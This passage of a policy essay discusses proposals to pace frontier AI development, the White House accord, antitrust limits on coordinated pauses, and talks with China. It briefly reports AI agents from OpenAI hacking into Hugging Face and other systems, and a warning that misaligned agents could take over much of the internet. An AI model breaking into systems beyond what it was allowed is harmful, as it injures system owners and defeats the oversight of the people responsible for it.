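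The fullest proposal from a developer is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). It proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

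Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he did not propose a number. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a good one about when to slow down, but it is a weak reason to delay drafting treaties, since governments took decades to negotiate a full nuclear test ban.

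The independent plans start with the restriction, to allow time for talks. Amodei starts with inspection, which is much easier because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for China. This order also postpones the decision that requires the largest sacrifice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) went further and included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without human help, among five principles for legislation. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

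### From training pauses to a White House accord

Developers had by then shown that they could pause some training temporarily. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the pseudonym Roon asked whether this was a success for the July statement, but wanted the companies to act before an accident next time. The hacks are a simpler explanation for the pauses than the statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which neither company could provide alone.

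In his first essay, published around 12 September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss certain safety issues. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law.

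Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told journalists at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen", though he conceded that guardrails were possible. The next day he called the danger a hoax in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference.

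*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump was also suspicious, asking when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and added that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if the companies were frightened, they should slow down without asking anyone.

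On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

No nonprofit leader or ordinary employee signed. Huang, one of the signatories, had an especially strong reason to oppose a compute limit because Nvidia sells the chips that such a limit would restrict. He had also dismissed the risks as overblown.

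The accord asks developers for internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. It doesn't cap compute or limit the speed of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now it creates no legal duty, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn these measures into law.

A separate order that day directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while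 Amodei called it only "a start".

Basu also notes that the *New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. OpenAI's president took part in the talks, but the people who had given the warnings did not. If a company is represented only by executives, a government hears only the warnings they choose to pass on.

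The accord may still help outside testers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with good access could collect some of the evidence a pacing agreement would need, but developers choose whom to hire, as they do for Illinois's audits.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in early December, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would rise almost fifteenfold in that time (6^1.5). If passed, SB 27 would take effect on 1 April 2027, less than four months after its introduction.

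### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

US antitrust law makes it risky for executives to negotiate a slowdown among themselves. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts examine most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms. But when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification, and a promise by several developers to stop making new models looks like an agreement to restrict output.

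Safety may not be a good defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument based on catastrophic AI risk, but a company's lawyer would have to recommend going through years of litigation to find out.

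The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test leads several developers to stop similar work. Letting each developer decide for itself whether to stop carries little legal risk, but gives little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement among the developers is riskiest. It is safer for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still stop a competitor's work. The features that make a pause reliable, such as notification, inspection and punishment for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

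On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and a court order. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it relies on press reports and executives' public statements rather than leaked documents.

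The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Even if the companies win, their lawyers will probably tell executives to say less about such talks, so the public will know less about them.

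Opinions differ on whether the companies need new protection from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because a company that stops training when the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. The White House accord offers much less protection, since the president can't exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary pledge with them.

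These rules make staff and nonprofits more useful, because they can prepare a law that would let executives adopt limits they can't safely arrange among themselves. The Supreme Court has long protected genuine efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even when competitors act together and the law would reduce competition. Employees of rival developers can therefore ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development with little antitrust risk. A nonprofit that doesn't compete with the developers can draft the text, though it would be in legal danger if it secretly carried promises between them.

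### What would China accept?

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Neither group can negotiate on behalf of a government, but they can work out terms that both countries might accept.

Suppose the best American model took 10^26 operations to train and the best Chinese one took 5 × 10^25. If both countries accept a cap of 10^26, Chinese developers can double the size of their training runs while American developers cannot increase theirs, so Washington would object. If each country instead freezes at its present level, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the agreement lasts, and Beijing has little reason to sign. Smuggled chips or better Chinese algorithms could make either deal look worse within a year.

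In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. He proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade if China refuses a mutual deal. Only a government can make such a threat, and China could respond by restricting trade too.

Amodei wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. In his first essay, he also said that coordinated pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. He may have to say this to get a hearing in Washington, but his proposal is close to the arrangement Salib thinks China will reject. Plan A instead treats China as a partner in regulation from the start. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the plan calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin".

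The one small step so far is the White House's effort to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. A hotline requires much less trust than a compute cap, because neither country has to inspect the other's data centres. Nonprofits could help test harder forms of verification, as NRDC did with seismometers in Kazakhstan, if both governments let them try the methods in a few data centres.

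### Who should negotiate?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide how to slow it down. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed his plan. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, but the objection is still strong because a sincere executive can favour terms that suit the company without noticing.

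Anthropic's proposals support Karpf's concern. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By October, Anthropic was circulating the draft bill that, in Hashim's view, arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The general principle held up better under public criticism than the detailed text, which is what negotiators have to agree on.

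Staff would be better placed to correct an executive's claims, but they would make poor negotiators on their own. Many own shares in the companies they would be restricting. Nobody elected them, and the people who signed the July statement disagreed about whether the world should slow down at all. Staff also can't promise anything on their employer's behalf. If a government official asked an engineer whether Anthropic would accept a cap of 10^25 operations, the engineer could explain what the cap would stop but couldn't say whether the company would agree to it.

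Nonprofits can defend a strict limit without arguing against their own employer. They have drafted treaties, and METR has some experience inspecting a developer. But they lack most of developers' private data, nobody elected them either, and some depend on donors who own shares in Anthropic. A nonprofit that has campaigned for a halt may also find it hard to admit that a weaker limit would work.

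It seems best for governments to negotiate, with company staff and nonprofits as technical advisers who can challenge each other. If a company's engineer said that a proposed cap would stop useful medical research, an outside evaluator with access to the company's training records could check how many of its medical models had exceeded the cap. The engineer could likewise explain what an outsider had missed in claiming that a developer could easily comply. Both would need protection from retaliation and permission to show officials confidential information. Governments have interests of their own, especially in military AI and in beating their rivals, so at least some advisers should be free to publish their disagreements.

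The same arrangement could decide when to lift a limit. Pachocki's proposal would let a developer cross a limit once it could monitor its models well enough, which somebody would have to judge. The developer's own safety researchers know the models best, but their managers would be waiting to start the next training run. An embedded evaluator would be freer to refuse approval, but might not know which results to ask for. An agreement could require both to approve in writing, with a government regulator deciding if they disagreed.
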